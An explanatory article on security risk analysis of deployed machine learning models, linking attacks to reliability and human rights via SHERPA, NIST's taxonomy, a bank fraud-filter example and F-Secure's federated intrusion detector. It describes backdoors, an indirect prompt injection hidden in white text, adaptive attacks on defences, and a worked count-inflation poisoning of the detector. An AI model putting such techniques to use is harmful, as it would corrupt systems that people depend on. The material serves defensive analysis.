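# Security risk analysis of deployed machine learning models and its bearing on reliability and human rights

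## What a security risk analysis of a model is, and why rights come into it

A security risk analysis of a machine learning model is a study of who might attack the model while it is in use, how they would do it, what damage would follow, and which protections are worth having. Engineers have long done this for ordinary software. Machine learning gives attackers a new target because a model's behaviour comes from data rather than rules a programmer wrote, so anyone who can influence the data can influence the behaviour. Rights matter here because organisations use these models to decide, for example, who may open a benefits account or whose photographs an investigator looks at.

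SHERPA, a research project that the European Union funded from 2018 to 2021, was one attempt to connect security and rights. *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)* (2021), the project's flyer, names Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University in Leicester as coordinator. "Smart information systems" was the project's term for AI combined with big data analytics. CORDIS, the EU's public record of research projects, lists eleven partners from six countries, including companies, standards bodies, ethics committees and people from the arts. According to SHERPA's *AI ethics and human rights*, the partners drew on ten case studies, five scenarios, 45 interviews, a survey with more than 300 respondents and a Delphi study, which puts questions to a panel of experts in rounds. The project ended with nine recommendations, one of them on security.

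In SHERPA's *Security*, the page for that recommendation, the project asks designers, developers, integrators and operators of AI systems to carry out a "bespoke" analysis of threats and risks. It offers four pieces of advice:

- List the threats and study them before designing any protection, because different systems and different attacks often need different protection.
- Examine the assumptions about training data, for instance how far the data of one customer of a digital service can be expected to resemble the data of another.
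- Monitor and analyse incoming data in real time where an attack could do substantial harm, since careful design beforehand is often not enough.
- Consider a managed monitoring service, in which specialists look after the monitoring, if the automatic monitor is not precise or confident enough at picking out malicious inputs.

The advice has a narrower origin than its wording suggests. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, tested attacks and defences on a single anomaly detector at the security company F-Secure, the project's technical partner. They addressed the same four points only to people who run models that learn continually from many clients' data. The published recommendation changed "clients" to "digital service customers" and "poisoned inputs" to "malicious inputs". That may well be a fair generalisation, but the evidence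 for it has to come from other systems.

Not every analysis starts from a single system. For its *Principles for the security of machine learning*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre worked through hypothetical attacks on a generic machine learning workflow and derived principles meant to apply whatever the data, algorithm or place of use. A generic list takes less work than a bespoke analysis and leaves fewer obvious gaps. The case for a bespoke analysis depends on the list missing something that matters in the particular system.

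The four points rest on SHERPA's broader argument that most safeguards for ethics and human rights in AI rely on technical systems working properly, so security is a "necessary condition" for reliability and an "enabler" of the safeguards. On a separate recommendations site, SHERPA went further and called security a necessary condition of the rights safeguards too. This stronger claim seems doubtful, because a right to have a human official reconsider a machine's decision can still help someone after an attacker has corrupted the machine. But others shared the general idea. Marchal and colleagues report a talk by Juhan Lepassaar, head of the EU's cybersecurity agency, who counted 84 initiatives on ethical principles for AI but no concrete cybersecurity framework.

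The claim would be doubtful if insecure systems proved reliable, or if securing a system restricted people's rights more than the attacks would have. Systems in daily use, from car cameras to welfare scoring, provide evidence on both.

### Where an attacker can reach a trained model

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gradually changes these numbers until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. For a spam filter, developers supply messages that people have marked as spam or wanted, and training produces parameters that turn the words of a new message into a probability of spam, without anyone writing rules for particular words. A deployed model is the trained model in real use, together with the software, data feeds and people around it. For the spam filter, these include the mail server, the "report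 spam" button and the staff who release messages from quarantine.

An attacker can influence a model's training data by contributing examples, which anyone with an email account can do for a spam filter. Anyone who can use the system can choose its inputs, and anyone who can see its outputs can study them and try again. If a company downloads the model file from a supplier, an attacker may be able to edit or replace it on the way. An attacker may also tamper with the surrounding software, including third-party libraries, which are often open source. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attackers by which of these things they control. It adds that being able to read the code, data or parameters, even without being able to change them, can be crucial for mounting the stronger attacks.

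Their classification leaves ordinary break-ins to conventional cybersecurity. An analysis of a deployed model has to include them, because an attacker will take whichever route is easiest.

### The kinds of attack

Security engineers describe damage as a loss of confidentiality (only the right people can see the information), integrity (the system's data and answers are what they should be) or availability (the system works when its users need it).

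An adversarial input is one that someone has crafted to make a trained model give a wrong answer, and using one is an evasion attack. A spammer who writes "l0ttery" to get past a filter is attacking the filter's integrity in this way. Evasion happens at scale outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me, which several US state agencies used for unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors later described a New Jersey man who wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past the same service, as part of a 2.5 million dollar fraud.

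Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, sellers can poison a shopping site's recommendations by flooding it with fake five-star reviews. An attack that corrupts only a few chosen answers breaks the model's integrity, and one that makes the whole model useless breaks its availability. Researchers broke the availability of a spam filter by sending it spam padded with long runs of ordinary words until it began to reject legitimate mail. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's filter, and in 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. Both systems were open to these attacks because they kept learning from new data after release.

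A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants by poisoning and that shows only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, an office door camera might recognise staff correctly all year but also unlock the door for any stranger wearing a certain pair of sunglasses. This breaks integrity, and researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. The usual form of the attack is hard to carry out because the attacker must influence both the training data and the input at the time of use.

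In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A job applicant might write "rank this candidate first" in white letters on a white page that a recruiter's tool will summarise. This breaks integrity, but Vassilev and colleagues also list the technique under availability and privacy, because an attacker can instruct a model to stop working or to pass on information it can access.

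Training-data extraction means recovering pieces of the training data by querying or inspecting a model. For example, a phone keyboard trained on its users' messages breaches confidentiality if it completes "my door code is" with a neighbour's real code. Membership inference reveals only whether a given person's record was in the training set, but if the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, that is enough to reveal the person's diagnosis.

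Two further attacks mostly harm the operator. In model extraction, an attacker asks a model enough questions to build a working copy from its answers. This breaks confidentiality, and the attacker can use the copy to prepare other attacks in private. An energy-latency attack breaks availability by sending inputs that make the model do as much computing as possible, which leaves less capacity for other users.

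### Reliability when someone chooses the inputs

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required of it over a stated period and under stated conditions. Developers commonly estimate it by running the trained model on examples held back from training and counting the errors. This works if the inputs in use resemble the held-back examples, but an attacker's inputs don't.

Some invented figures make the size of the problem visible. Let $e$ be the error rate on ordinary messages, $q$ the share of messages that come from attackers, and $s$ the attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that reach their goal. The true failure rate is then

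$(1-q)\,e + q\,s$

A test on ordinary data measures only $e$. With $e$ at 0.1%, $q$ at 1% and $s$ at 90%, the filter fails on about 1% of messages, ten times the rate measured in the test. $q$ can also rise, because people use a trick more once it works. Retrying also helps them. If each variation of a message has only a 1% chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, 300 variations give a 95% chance that at least one gets through.

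The same formula shows when SHERPA's claim fails. If $q$ is zero, the second term vanishes, and even a model that any competent attacker could fool is as reliable as its test score indicates. For a model that sorts one farm's apples, $q$ may stay at zero for years. Security is necessary for reliability only where somebody has a reason and a way to attack, which is a good argument for SHERPA's advice to start by listing the threats.

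Defending a model can also make it fail more often. Adversarial training, one of the most promising defences against evasion, adds adversarial inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary data. Suppose it cuts $s$ from 90% to 40% but raises $e$ from 0.1% to 1%. At $q$ = 1%, the hardened filter fails about 1.4% of the time, more often than the original. If all errors are equally bad, the hardened filter is better only when attacks exceed roughly 1.8% of the traffic. Vassilev and colleagues also report a trade-off between robustness and fairness guarantees, which matters when the errors affect people.

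Measuring $s$ is hard. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. One group of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and another beat 13 defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A success rate measured with known attacks is therefore a lower bound on what a determined attacker can achieve. Attackers also use simple methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred the images.

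Among the other attacks, poisoning that degrades a model across the board usually lowers its ordinary accuracy scores. A backdoored model can pass every ordinary test because the tests don't contain the trigger. Leaks don't affect accuracy, so a medical model could answer every question correctly and still reveal a patient's record. Whether that makes the model unreliable depends on whether it was required to keep the record secret, so someone has to write down that requirement before the model's reliability can be judged.

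### Rights, and how to judge harm to them

The European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950 and binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. In its toolkit for public officials, the Council distinguishes rights that states may balance against other interests from rights that they may not. Freedom from torture is an absolute right, with no exceptions. The right to private and family life, in Article 8, is qualified, so states may interfere with it to protect other people or the wider public interest. Most of what machine learning systems do with people's data falls under Article 8.

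Under the usual test, set out in WJEC's *Specific Provisions within the ECHR*, a teaching text from a Welsh exam board, a state may interfere with a qualified right only if the interference is prescribed by law, and necessary and proportionate in a democratic society for a legitimate aim. The first requirement means that a law must allow the measure. Whether the measure is necessary and proportionate depends on whether it serves its aim, whether something milder would have done, and whether the gain justifies what the people affected lose. Security evidence helps to show whether a measure serves its aim. A scanner that offenders can evade by cropping a picture still intrudes on everyone else, and its attack success rate should count in deciding whether it is necessary.

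The test also applies to security measures. SHERPA's third piece of advice, real-time monitoring of inputs, can mean that somebody reviews the text, photos or speech that people submit to a system. But states also have positive obligations to take active steps to protect rights, as well as negative obligations not to interfere with them. A health service that leaves patient data in a model open to extraction may have failed in a positive obligation, even though it did not intend to expose anyone.

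The Convention places its duties on states. For companies, the usual reference is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under their commentary, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, the severity of an impact depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding guide to rights impact assessments of AI systems, uses nearly the same variables. Scale is the seriousness of the harm. Scope covers how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo it. The assessment also includes the probability of the harm.

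These variables can change how engineers rank a list of risks. A poisoned spam filter that loses a day's mail for a million people has wide scope, but the harm to each person is small and the operator can restore the messages. An extraction attack that reveals one patient's HIV status affects one person, but patching the model cannot undo the disclosure.

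## How an analysis is carried out, from system description to risk rating

Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a day and uses a machine learning model to catch fraudulent ones. The model scores each transfer between 0 and 1. The bank blocks transfers with very high scores, sends doubtful ones to a human analyst and lets the rest through. Customers report transfers they did not make, and once a month the bank retrains the model on those reports and the analysts' decisions.

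A security risk analysis of this filter has nine steps. The bank draws a diagram of the system, lists its assets, writes a threat model, enumerates threats, tests the plausible ones, rates their likelihood and impact, chooses protections, records the remaining risk and sets up monitoring. In practice, people go back and forth between the steps, because a test often reveals a data feed missing from the diagram.

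### Drawing the system and describing its attackers

The drawing shows where data comes from, what happens to it and who receives the result. Its most useful feature is the trust boundaries, the points where data from someone the bank does not control enters a part that it does control. The fraud filter has several. Transfer requests come from customers' phones, which may be stolen. Customers also send the fraud reports that the bank turns into training labels. A supplier sends a daily list of suspicious devices. Analysts work for the bank, but one of them could take a bribe, so a careful team draws a boundary there too.

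*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) compares how data scientists build a model in the laboratory with how companies run one, using Uber's and Google's platforms as references. In the laboratory, somebody runs scripts by hand on a fixed data set and a single machine, while in production a cluster of computers automatically pulls in live data, retrains the model, checks it and puts it into service. The paper lists 15 components worth protecting, including the labelling process, the store of past models and the software that monitors performance. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) offers questions for each stage, such as who could read the data, how the deployed model gets its inputs, and whether logs exist in case someone challenges a decision.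 Without a log, a customer whose rent payment the bank has blocked has little evidence with which to contest the decision.

The drawing also needs to include the parts of the system that don't use machine learning. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) gives Facebook's spam detection as an example. Its early layers stop attacks that rely on volume, every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. A spammer has to get past every layer and can't easily tell which one caught him, because the verdict is delayed. Analyzing only the bank's model would overstate the risk from attacks that other parts of the system would stop, and would miss other risks, such as an analyst who releases a friend's transfer.

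The next step is to list the assets, the things worth protecting. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) defines an asset as a valuable resource that an organisation owns. On that definition, the bank would list the model file, the payment histories in the training data, the labels and the thresholds for blocking. It would leave out a customer's ability to pay her rent on time, which the bank doesn't own but can take away with a wrong decision. If the analysis is to address human rights, it should list that ability too.

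For the threat model, Breier and colleagues suggest asking about the attacker's motive, goal, skill and equipment. Bitton and colleagues separate what attackers can access from what they know. For example, a fraudster who opens an account can send transfers and see whether they go through. He never sees the scores, but he knows the filter's purpose and can guess many of its signals. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, consider three positions rather than guessing at identities: someone who can tamper with software or models the organisation gets from others, someone who uses the system's ordinary interface, and an insider with authorised access to data.

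The analyst also needs to define the attacker's goal carefully. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that real attackers want more than to fool a model. A fraudster, for example, wants money, so if his transfer passes the filter but the bank recalls it an hour later, the attack has failed even though it fooled the model.

### Enumerating the threats

The team now lists what could go wrong. Several tools exist for this, and they differ in where they make people look.

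STRIDE is a checklist from conventional software security, named for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). The team goes through all six at each part of the drawing. Checking for repudiation, which means denying something one did, reveals a threat that is easy to forget. A customer can send money to a friend, then report the transfer as fraud and claim a refund, which leaves a false label in the training data. STRIDE helps less with evasion, because a fraudster who splits a theft into ordinary-looking payments hasn't broken into anything. Bitton and colleagues count evasion as tampering, but the team must already know about evasion to look for it there. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, try to close this gap by pairing the STRIDE categories with controls specific to machine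 learning.

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal. The team writes "steal money from a customer's account" at the top, lists ways to achieve it, and keeps breaking those down until it reaches steps whose cost someone can estimate. Some steps are alternatives, and others must be combined. A tree for the bank would show that phoning a customer and talking him into making the transfer costs the attacker less than studying the model.

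Two other tools are catalogues. Vassilev and colleagues give each attack in their NIST taxonomy a code and index it by the kind of damage it does, so a team can check whether the drawing shows a way to carry out each attack. They call their terminology a starting point and leave out flaws that cause failures without an attacker. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, beginning with their early research into a target. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats, 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported harms) and 55 from research papers, and found that ATLAS lacked several, including the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces. They used a language model to extract details from more than 300 articles, so the counts may not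 be exact.

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small American research group, focuses on design. It lists 78 risks across nine parts of a generic system, from raw data to outputs. Many can arise without an attacker. One is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs come back to it as data. The bank has a version of this, because it seldom learns whether a transfer it blocked was really fraud, and a wrong block can become a label that leads to more wrong blocks. McGraw and colleagues also reverse SHERPA's claim, arguing that an unreliable and fragile system cannot be secure. Both claims may be true, in which case the analysis has to cover careless engineering as well as attackers.

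An attack graph serves the same purpose as an attack tree, but a program builds it instead of a person. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source tool that works from logical rules. One rule states that if a program listens on a network, has a flaw that outsiders can exploit, and the attacker can reach it, then the attacker can run code on that machine. They added facts about machine learning, such as which machine holds the training data for which model. For the bank, the tool could then derive that a flaw in a forgotten reporting server lets an intruder reach the labels, that the labels train the filter, and that the filter could come to let the intruder's transfers through. MulVAL finds all such paths in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network, whereas earlier tools needed exponential time. However, somebody has to keep writing rules for new techniques.

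| Tool | A threat to the filter that it helps to find | One that it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A thief uses an analyst's login to release blocked transfers | Payments that mimic a customer's usual rent |
| Attack tree | Bribing an analyst may cost less than fooling the model | Any goal that nobody put at the top, such as learning who banks there |
| NIST taxonomy | Membership inference from the filter's answers | A stolen password |
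| MITRE ATLAS | A fraudster studies what the bank has published about its model | A feedback loop with no attacker |
| Architectural risk analysis | The device supplier changes its format and the model misreads the list | The order in which an intruder would combine small flaws |
| Attack graph | A path from one weak server to the training data | A bribe, or any technique without a rule |

Two assessors using any of these tools could give different ratings. Huang and colleagues make this criticism of ATLAS and of government guidance such as the NCSC's principles, and their 2026 framework is meant to fix this. An assessor inspects files such as build logs and lists of software components, and scores each protection from 0 to 3 under written rules. A program then calculates how feasible each ATLAS technique remains. Huang and colleagues have so far tried this research prototype on five open-source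 projects.

### Testing the plausible attacks

The bank can't test everything, so it picks threats that the attackers in its threat model could carry out. Testers measure the attack success rate for evasion by altering a set of known frauds, running them through a copy of the filter, and counting how many get through.

Laboratory results are a poor guide to the security of a deployed model. Researchers usually call a model robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of maliciously altered test examples correctly. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), it remains unclear how this standard applies to real deployments. In much of the research on images, the attacker can change each pixel only slightly, whereas a payment fraudster can choose any amount, time and payee, as long as he ends up with the money.

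Testers also have to use adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the specific defence being tested. Many attacks on models follow the gradient, a calculation that shows which small changes to an input would increase the model's error fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the model any harder to fool, so a tester who relies on gradients will wrongly report that it works. The standard demonstration is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which presents three techniques for getting round this problem. The researchers used them to break seven of nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. A later section describes adaptive attacks on an email assistant.

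Suppose a bank adds a rule that holds any large transfer to a new payee. Testers who don't know the rule keep sending large transfers, see nearly all of them stopped and report a success rate of 5%. Testers who know it can get around it without any mathematics, by sending the payee ten pounds a week for a month before sending the large sum.

The result also depends on how much effort testers spend. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), attacks on a malware detector tended to do better when they tried more candidates at each step, until further trials added little. The number of tries is a weak guide to how much effort an attack takes a person. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team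 needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

If every attempt fails, the bank can still estimate an upper limit on the probability of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures in a row, the bank can therefore be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 1%.

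The rule holds only for tests drawn in the same way as real use. The bank can meet that condition for ordinary errors by picking 300 of last week's transfers at random and having an expert check them. It can't for attacks, because attackers don't choose at random. If the filter passes any payment to one unusual type of savings account, and the testers' random attempts include that type once in 10,000 tries, 300 attempts would miss the flaw 97% of the time. The testers would then put the success rate below 1%, which is correct for random attempts, but a fraudster who finds the flaw, or buys it from someone who has, would succeed every time.

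### Rating likelihood and impact

Risk is commonly the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. To get from a test result to a statement about reliability, the bank can use the failure-rate formula from the previous section, $(1-q)\,e + q\,s$, where $q$ is the share of attacked inputs, $e$ the ordinary error rate and $s$ the attack success rate. Let $q$ be 0.1%, $e$ 1% and $s$ 80%:

$0.999 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.8 \approx 0.0108$

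The failure rate rises from 1% to 1.08%, which would look like noise on a chart. In a day, ordinary errors affect about 9,990 transfers and successful attacks affect 800. But for the thousand customers whom fraudsters target that day, the filter fails four times in five. If fraudsters prefer older customers, the service is much less reliable for them than for younger customers, and the overall rate doesn't show the difference. Being targeted is a distinct condition of use, so the bank needs to record failure rates for both targeted and untargeted customers.

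The errors also differ in the harm they cause. Most ordinary errors in this filter delay honest payments, which the bank can put right with a phone call and an apology, but a theft may take somebody's savings for good. Applying the Council of Europe's variables of scale, scope and reversibility, described in the previous section, moves the theft up the ranking even though it happens less often.

Teams usually grade likelihood and impact as low, medium or high, and some industries, such as carmaking, prescribe a procedure. Bitton and colleagues tried to be more exact by asking eight experts to compare attributes of attacks in pairs, for example whether it is harder for an attacker to get similar data or to interfere with a sensor. They combined the answers into a severity score for each attack. The experts agreed fairly well, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Evasion by attackers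 who see only the model's decisions ranked among the most severe attacks because it requires so little of the attacker. Poisoning scored fairly low because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

The low score for poisoning is probably wrong for the fraud filter. Any customer can change the training data by reporting a transfer. One customer has little influence, but a ring with several hundred accounts might have enough. The experts' general ranking depends on an assumption about access that the bank's drawing contradicts, which is a good argument for SHERPA's bespoke analysis. McGraw and colleagues similarly offer their generic list as a head start and write that each design deserves an analysis of its own.

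### The dispute over how common attacks are

Likelihood is harder to rate than impact, and researchers disagree about how much attacks on models matter in practice. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies should not adopt robust models, which resist adversarial inputs, because they are less accurate on ordinary inputs and can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train.

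The calculation uses much the same quantities as the failure-rate formula. It assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. Both assumptions favor the robust model. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only if the accuracy it gives up is less than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. For example, if a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, its robust replacement must give up less than 0.95 percentage points, so it must be more than 94.05% accurate. The bank's filter is 99% accurate and 0.1% of its inputs are attacks, so its replacement must give up less than a tenth of a point.

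Errors rarely cost the same, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a theft costs the bank fifty times as much as a wrongly delayed payment, the same equation shows that the bank breaks even when the robust filter gives up about 4.7 points. Its customers then face about 47,000 more wrong decisions a day. The result depends heavily on the attacked share and the cost of an attack, and someone has to estimate both.

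Raff and colleagues estimate the attacked share by judgement. They think an attacker who knows everything about a model usually has easier ways to do harm. For example, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could alter the patient's record instead. They consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company, and think other techniques largely solve the leaking of training data. The only category they call realistic is evasion by attackers with partial or minimal knowledge. They then review eight supposedly real-world cases and find mostly academic demonstrations, flaws that outsiders reported to the company, and attacks that ordinary measures would have weakened. In the clearest crime among the eight, thieves in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a government tax system's face check and collected 77 million dollars on fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues excluded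 attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. That makes sense in a study of machine learning techniques, but it leaves out the low-effort methods that criminals tend to prefer.

Apruzzese and colleagues reach a similar position. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also studied a security company's phishing detector, the source of the cropped and blurred phishing pages in the previous section. Those tricks were decades old and still worked. Most of the other pages that confused the detector were unlike anything in its training data. Their conference slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

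More recent work has not settled the matter. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detectors, repeats that no concrete evidence of such attacks exists, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim and adds no new search. Foundjem and colleagues' count from December 2025 covers kinds of threat, so it can't show how often any of them occurs. Of their 93 threats, 55 come from research papers and 38 from the two incident collections, and Raff and colleagues' review suggests that some of the ATLAS cases are demonstrations too.

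Incident collections probably undercount successful evasion, because the victim sees a loss but often never learns the cause. A bank that refunds a stolen transfer may not know whether the thief designed it to get past the filter. When a company does count attempts, as ID.me did, the number can be large.

Both sides of this dispute accept that criminals evade models with simple tricks. The doubt concerns the mathematical attacks that fill the research literature, and researchers have done little to show what these would cost a criminal. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found three that gave a cost in money. Raff and colleagues make an exception to their doubts for banks, governments and companies whose models other companies build on. For the fraud filter, simple evasion deserves a high likelihood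 rating and gradient-based evasion a low one for now. Raff and colleagues expect the second rating to rise, because as a company closes the easier routes, attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest one left.

### Choosing protections and recording what remains

According to Breier and colleagues, an organisation can reduce a risk, avoid it, transfer it or accept it. The bank could avoid some of the risk by not using the model for very large transfers, and it could transfer some of the risk to an insurer.

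Many protections lie outside the model. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring people to register before they can use a system, adding human-written rules, and retraining regularly so that a trick stops working after a while. Against poisoning, they recommend a digital signature on each labelled record, which exposes any later change. This would stop an intruder on the bank's server but not a customer who files a false report, because the bank would sign the false label itself. Secrecy also helps to some extent. In experiments Raff and colleagues cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% for attackers who knew everything. However, a customer who wants to contest a block may need the same information that the bank is hiding from fraudsters.

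The results go into a risk register. The bank's might contain these entries:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Protection | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster shapes transfers to look ordinary | High | High | Hold the first large payment to a new payee and phone the customer | Patient fraudsters; delays to honest payments |
| A ring of customers files false fraud reports | Medium | Medium | An analyst confirms each report before it becomes a label | Careless or bribed analysts |
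| An intruder alters training data | Low | High | Software updates; signatures on labelled records | Data that was false before signing |
| An outsider works out whether a person's record was in the training data | Low | Medium | Never show the score | Guesses from repeated test payments |

The last column should give numbers where the bank can get them. Suppose the hold on new payees cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 30% and raises the ordinary error rate from 1% to 1.2%. Each day the bank then prevents 500 more thefts and wrongly delays about 2,000 more legitimate transfers. The overall failure rate rises from 1.08% to 1.23%, so by that measure the hold has made the filter less reliable. Most people would still want the hold if the delay lasts an hour. If it lasts a week, somebody may lose a flat because the deposit came late, and the bank would have to reconsider the hold.

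Protections can lower the average risk without lowering the worst one. Huang and colleagues recalculated their ratings for five open-source projects, assuming each had strengthened the same set of protections. For KServe, software for running models, the combined score fell from 198 to 184, and the number of attack techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from two to nine. The worst single rating did not change, because the protections that would have blocked that technique were outside the set. Huang and colleagues caution that feasibility is not likelihood and that a high rating does not predict an attack. Neither they nor Vassilev and colleagues say how much risk is acceptable. Someone at the bank has to decide that and sign for it, and the customers who bear much of the residual risk usually have no part in the decision.

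Monitoring checks whether the ratings still hold. Raff and colleagues recommend regular audits of randomly chosen predictions, which give an upper limit on the share that are attacked. The $3/n$ rule is valid here because the sample comes from real use. If experts examine 3,000 random transfers and find no attack, attacks probably make up less than 0.1% of transfers, provided the experts can recognise them. The estimate goes out of date as soon as fraudsters learn something new, so the bank has to repeat the audit.

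Attackers can exploit the monitor itself. In many production systems a drop in performance triggers retraining, so a fraud ring that can cause the drop can also influence when the model learns from the ring's false reports. The bank should therefore have a person approve any retraining that an alarm triggers. It should also redo the analysis whenever it changes the model, the device supplier or the way it collects labels.

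## An intrusion detector trained on its customers' data

F-Secure's Process Launch Distribution model (PLD) looks for signs of a break-in by counting which programs start which other programs on its customers' computers. These counts are its only training data. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) showed how a single computer could corrupt the model for everybody who relied on it. Marchal and colleagues then built a defence and compared it with existing ones. SHERPA's four recommendations to developers come from this work.

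### What the detector counts

Programs routinely start other programs, as when a web browser starts a PDF reader to open a downloaded file. Break-ins often leave a trace in these launches, because attackers use ordinary programs in unusual combinations. Patel (2021), in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, gives the example of Microsoft Word starting the Windows command prompt. Word starts many programs, and many programs start the command prompt, but Word almost never does. When it does, the cause is usually a malicious document received by email.

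PLD looks for pairs like this one, where both programs are common but the combination is rare. If one of the programs is rare, the launch is more likely to be an installer or an update, and an alert would waste an analyst's time.

The score for a parent program A starting a child program B uses four counts. $n_{AB}$ is the number of times A started B, $n_A$ the number of times A started anything, $n_B$ the number of times anything started B, and $N$ the number of all launches. Leaving out some small constants that keep the result stable when counts are near zero, the formula is

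$\text{score}(A,B) = \dfrac{n_{AB}/N}{(n_A/N)\,(n_B/N)} = \dfrac{n_{AB}\,N}{n_A\,n_B}$

The score compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur if programs started each other at random. Statisticians call the logarithm of this ratio pointwise mutual information. A score of 1 means the pair is as common as chance predicts, and a score near 0 is suspicious.

Suppose that out of 22.5 million program launches, Word made 50,000, and 450,000 opened the command prompt. Word would be expected by chance to have opened the command prompt 50,000 × 450,000 / 22,500,000 = 1,000 times. If it did so three times, the score is 3 / 1,000 = 0.003.

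The counts come from the customers' machines, called clients. Each client keeps a table with the number of launches for every pair it has seen. At regular intervals it sends the table to a central server, the aggregator, which adds the tables together and sends the total back to every client as a global table. This is a simple form of federated learning, in which many parties each train a local model on their own data and a server combines the models into a shared one. The local model here is the table of counts, though in most federated learning it is a neural network.

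The aggregator then sorts all launches by score and divides them into anomaly categories. The category depends on what share of launches have a lower score. Kirichenko and colleagues number the categories differently from Marchal and colleagues, and the cut-offs show how the two scales line up:

| Position of the launch, counting up from the lowest score | Category in Marchal and colleagues | Category in Kirichenko and colleagues |
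|---|---|---|
| Above the lowest 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% to 10% | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 3 | 20 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 4 | 30 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 5 | 40 |
| 0.0001% to 0.001% | 6 | 50 |

Both scales extend to rarer launches, the first up to 10 and the second up to 90. A security analyst would ignore a launch in category 1 and look closely at one in category 6 on the first scale or 50 on the second.

### Three ways to poison the table

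The attacker in these experiments has found a flaw in a common program on a victim's machine and wants to use it to start another common program without raising an alarm. He controls one client and can write anything in its table. He can also read the latest global table, which the aggregator sends to every client, so he can calculate scores as PLD does.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the attack on the tables of 247 real machines, which recorded 22,478,835 launches of 41,975 different pairs over 24 hours. The average machine reported 91,007 launches, but one reported 5,610,402, about a quarter of the total. Differences this large are normal because software developers' machines can start thousands of short-lived processes in a single job, but they also make it easier for an attacker to go unnoticed.

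The simplest attack inflates the count of the pair that the attacker wants to use. In the invented example, he adds 5,000 launches of the command prompt by Word to his own table. This also raises the totals for both programs, so the new score is

$\dfrac{5{,}003 \times 22{,}505{,}000}{55{,}000 \times 455{,}000} \approx 4.5$

The score has risen about 1,500-fold from 0.003, and the pair now looks more common than chance predicts. The attacker has added about 5% to what an average client reports. Every client then downloads the poisoned global table.

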